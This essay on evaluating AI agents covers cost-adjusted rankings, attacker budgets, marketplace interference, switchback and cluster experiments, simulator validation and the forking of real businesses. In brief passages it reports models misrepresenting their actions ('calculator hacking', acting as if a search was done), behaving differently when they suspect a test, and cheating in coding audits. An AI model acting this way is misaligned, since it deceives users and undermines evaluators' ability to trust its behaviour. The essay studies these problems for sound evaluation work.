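Costs can change which agent ranks first, as Xue found with trading policies, so a tester should publish the ranking under several conditions. Xu and colleagues recommend testing in two stages. The tester first deducts costs from a fixed record of trades to see how much of the paper profit they remove. The tester then reruns the agent under any conditions that would change its later decisions, such as delays or a shortage of cash.

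In the rerun, the agent should be told the costs that a real user would know. Xue's prompts didn't tell the language models which trading conditions applied, so the models could respond only after seeing the results of their earlier orders. A purchasing agent in the same position would waste money. Suppose half its orders save $17 each on paper and the other half save $3. After the $3 price rise and the $1 fee, each order in the second half loses $1. An agent that expects these costs can skip those orders and save $5,525 on the remaining 425 completed orders, instead of $5,100 on all 850.

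Trading less doesn't always protect a strategy's ranking. Xue also tested a version of the risk-parity rule that traded only when a holding had drifted more than five percentage points from its target. It made about a quarter fewer trades under the default conditions, but in volatile markets it still fell from first place to sixth when Xue added the costs.

The tester should limit what it reveals to the agent. A buyer can look up a marketplace's fees but not how a particular seller will respond next month. An agent that receives the simulator's price-response formula therefore has an easier problem in the test than it will have in deployment.

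### How strong should the opponent be?

A claim that an agent resisted attack means little without a description of the attacker. Xu and colleagues ask researchers to specify what the attacker can change, by how much, and what information it has. If the attacker learns, the tester should also report how many attempts the attacker made, how much computing it used, and whether the agent stayed the same while the attacker practised.

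The number of attempts alone can greatly change the result. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100. An attacker that learns may do better. Plotting success against the number of attempts, or against the amount of compute used, is therefore more useful than reporting one average.

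The choice of the opponent's budget is arguably arbitrary. An agent can look safe or hopeless depending on whether its opponent gets an hour of computing or a year, and there is no natural cutoff. But a static test also assumes a budget, since it gives the opponent no attempts at all, and that is rarely the most plausible assumption when money is at stake.

The value of an attack can give a rough upper limit on what attackers would spend on it. If sellers could gain at most $2,550 by exploiting the purchasing agent, few would spend $100,000 learning how. The limit rises if thousands of companies use the same model. It is a poor guide to attackers with other motives, such as the Wall Street Journal reporters who wanted a story. A tester can publish results at several budgets and let each buyer pick the one closest to what they expect attackers to spend.

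As with KataGo, the tester needs to train a new opponent after every repair, which makes the design expensive to maintain. Paying people to attack the agent for a fixed number of hours is cheaper, but the results depend on their skill.

### Why randomising single customers can fail

Measuring a reaction requires estimating what would have happened without the agent. Companies usually do this by giving a new product to a random half of their customers and comparing the two halves. The comparison works badly when both halves buy in the same market.

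Suppose 200 travellers visit a city each night and 100 rooms have a $40 discount. Without an agent, half the travellers find a discounted room, so the average saving is $20. A tester then gives 100 of them an agent that always finds the deals first. They take all 100 discounted rooms and save $40 each, while everyone else saves nothing. Comparing the two groups, the tester measures a benefit of $40 per traveller. But if all 200 travellers have the agent, there are still only 100 discounted rooms, so the average saving is $20, the same as without the agent.

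Researchers call this interference, and it can be large. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) cites Blake and Coey, who studied an eBay email campaign and concluded that ignoring interference roughly doubled the apparent effect. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) reports earlier estimates of the bias ranging from a third to 100% of the true effect.

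A price experiment can even point in the wrong direction, as Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues (2023) show. A discount on half the products in a shop may look profitable because it draws customers away from the other half. Once every product has the discount, there are no full-price products left to draw customers from, and the shop may earn less than before. They also found a way to remove this bias when the experiment splits products equally between the two prices, but it relies on their model of the market.

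### Whole markets and alternating periods

One remedy is to randomise whole markets. In the hotel example, every traveller in ten randomly chosen cities would have the agent, and nobody in ten other cities would. The average saving would be about $20 in both groups, correctly showing that the agent doesn't help travellers overall.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Airbnb in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, which studied a fee increase for some hosts. They grouped similar listings into clusters. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned the higher fee to individual listings. In each of the other clusters, all the listings paid the same fee. With individual assignment, they estimated that the increase reduced bookings by 0.345 per listing. Randomising whole clusters lowered that estimate by 19.76%, to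 about 0.277.

Some bias probably remained, since guests can choose between listings in different clusters. The main cause seems to have been guests switching to cheaper listings, not hosts copying each other. Over a month, only 21.3% of hosts viewed even one listing's page in their own area.

The drawback is lower precision. Twenty cities provide only 20 data points, however many travellers visit them. If average savings differ between cities by a standard deviation of $6 for unrelated reasons, comparing ten cities with ten others gives a standard error of about $2.70, so the comparison would usually fail to detect a real benefit of $4.

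A tester with only one market can switch the agent on and off over time. *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (2022) cites accounts of these "switchback" experiments at the ride company Lyft and the delivery company DoorDash. In the hotel example, everyone would get the agent on randomly chosen nights, and nobody would get it on the other nights.

Reactions may last longer than a night, though. A hotel that raises its prices after dealing with the agent on Monday may keep them high on Tuesday, when nobody has the agent. Tuesday then looks worse than a normal day without the agent, so the experiment understates the harm. Longer periods reduce this problem but allow fewer switches, which makes the estimate less precise. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) calls this trade-off central to the design. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020)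 proposes running a series of experiments to find out how long the effects last.

Another option is to discard the data from just after each switch. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) analyses a model in which earlier effects gradually fade. With T periods of data, the error of a simple comparison shrinks no faster than 1/∛T, so halving it takes at least eight times as much data. Discarding a suitable interval after each switch lets the error shrink in proportion to √(log T / T), so halving it takes slightly more than four times as much data.

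Switching suits environments that react quickly, as taxi prices do on a busy evening. It would work poorly for a rival that takes 18 days to answer a price cut, because that rival might never respond properly to an agent that appears every other day. Holtz and colleagues raise a similar problem with Airbnb, where guests often visit the site several times over days or weeks before booking. Using whole markets is better for slow reactions, provided the test lasts long enough.

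Columbia Business School describes a third method, which randomises both buyers and sellers. Holtz and colleagues explain that the change then applies only when the buyer and the seller are both in the treatment group. This design suits a purchasing agent quite well, because the tester can restrict which sellers it deals with. Comparing the different buyer-seller pairs helps measure competition among buyers and among sellers.

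### Checking a simulator against live results

Simulators avoid many of these difficulties, but evaluators have to show that simulated results resemble real ones. The best check is to publish the simulator's forecast, then run a live trial and compare the two.

Robotics researchers already do something similar. *SimFoundry* (2026) describes a system that builds simulated scenes from videos of real ones. Across seven tasks and five types of robot-control software, the correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.911. The simulator rarely misranked the programs, and those it did misrank performed similarly in reality. This is encouraging for simulators in general, but the objects a robot handles don't adapt to its behaviour as a reactive environment would.

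In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested forecasts of how often OpenAI's models would misbehave. They took real ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. They compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the two rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

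That figure makes the forecasts look better than they were, because a high correlation is easy to get when some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

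Their method is also closer to a replay than to an interactive simulation, because it stops after one reply and leaves out how users adapt to the model. Simulating a reactive environment is harder because it requires modeling that adaptation. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compared markets of language-model agents with an earlier experiment in which people traded under almost the same rules. Around 50% to 60% of human sellers took part in the market, while participation among agents was often close to 100%. In some versions, simulated customers kept coming back even when they would have earned more by staying out. A simulation with such customers could badly overestimate the profits of an agent that cheats them.

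A simulator can also give the right total for the wrong reasons. Suppose a simulator predicts no refusals for the purchasing agent but a price rise of $3.90. It would forecast a saving of 1,000 × ($10 − $3.90 − $1), or $5,100, which is what the agent saved. But its forecast would be wrong for an agent that sellers refuse more often. The tester should therefore compare refusals, price changes and fees separately, at more than one scale.

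An imperfect simulator can still be accurate enough for some decisions. Suppose a more cautious purchasing agent saves $8 an order on paper, $2 less than the original, but sellers don't raise their prices in response to it. If the two agents are otherwise alike, the original is better only if sellers raise their prices by less than $2 an order in response to it. If the plausible range for that rise is $3 to $5, a tester can choose the cautious agent without knowing the exact figure. If the range is $1 to $3, the tester can't choose from the simulation alone, and a live trial may be worth running.

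### Copies of real businesses

Andon Labs is trying to combine real history with repeatable tests. It copies the agent's records and surroundings from a real business at a chosen moment, then continues in simulation. Petersson calls this forking.

A Gemini model running one of Andon Labs' radio stations played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. A single incident can't show how often a model would do this, so the company recreated the moment and ran it 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, though 25 refusals are compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

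Forking also makes it harder for the agent to recognize a test, which matters because some models behave differently when they think nobody can get hurt. When Petersson asked a copy of the San Francisco shop's agent whether it was in a simulation, it replied that it was running a very real store. One reply is weak evidence, but other work supports the idea that simulations can be hard to tell from real use. Williams and colleagues had a model judge whether conversations came from tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of conversations they had simulated as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations.

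Making a test look more like real use doesn't guarantee a different result. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real code and instructions to use in its tests. The tests' average score for passing as real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but how often the tested models cheated didn't change significantly.

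Forking has a more basic limitation for reactive environments, because every customer and supplier is simulated after the fork. The copy is most realistic at the moment of the fork, so it works well for testing a single decision, such as whether to play a song, but less well for finding out how suppliers will treat the shop six months later. Petersson doesn't compare the copies' forecasts with what the real businesses later did, which would be the obvious next test.

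Such copies could still help compare models that faced different conditions in real life. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 before fixed costs while running the Stockholm café, and GPT-5.5 seemed to do better after taking over. But Gemini faced unusual demand after newspapers covered the opening. Andon Labs could give each model a copy of the café from the same morning. It could also alternate them in the real café, although each would inherit whatever the other had ordered.

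### Costs for people who did not agree to a trial

The strongest objection to live trials is ethical. Sellers have to process an agent's strange orders, rivals may lose customers, and staff have to deal with its mistakes. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the café's agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its purchases on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame". These mistakes were fairly harmless, but a bad decision about someone's wages would do more harm.

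Andon Labs has protected its employees from some of these risks. Fortune (2026) reports that the company employs the two full-time workers in the San Francisco shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. The Stockholm café passed an inspection by Swedish labour authorities. These safeguards don't cover outsiders, such as a supplier who spends an afternoon answering an agent's emails.

A tester can limit the damage by starting with 100 orders, publishing a forecast for 1,000, and stopping if refusals or complaints exceed a limit chosen in advance. Paying for everything the agent orders is fairer to sellers than cancelling after collecting the data. A ban on unsolicited messages, like the one in MMM-Bench, also helps. For price experiments, Wager and Xu have studied changes large enough to measure but too small to upset the market's balance.

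Small steps give imprecise estimates. If sellers refuse two of the first 100 orders, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, and it may rise at the next step anyway. A tester who needs to know what happens at 10,000 orders will eventually have to either expose people to the effects of 10,000 orders or rely on a model.

Some trials shouldn't take place on live systems. Williams and colleagues note that an unreleased model with access to real systems could leak information or cause damage during the test meant to predict such harm. The case against testing a cyberattack on a company that hasn't agreed to it is even clearer. For an ordinary purchasing agent, the alternative to a small trial is often releasing the product to everyone, which exposes many more people to the same mistakes. That is a good reason to run the trial, but the tester should still cover any losses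 it causes other people.
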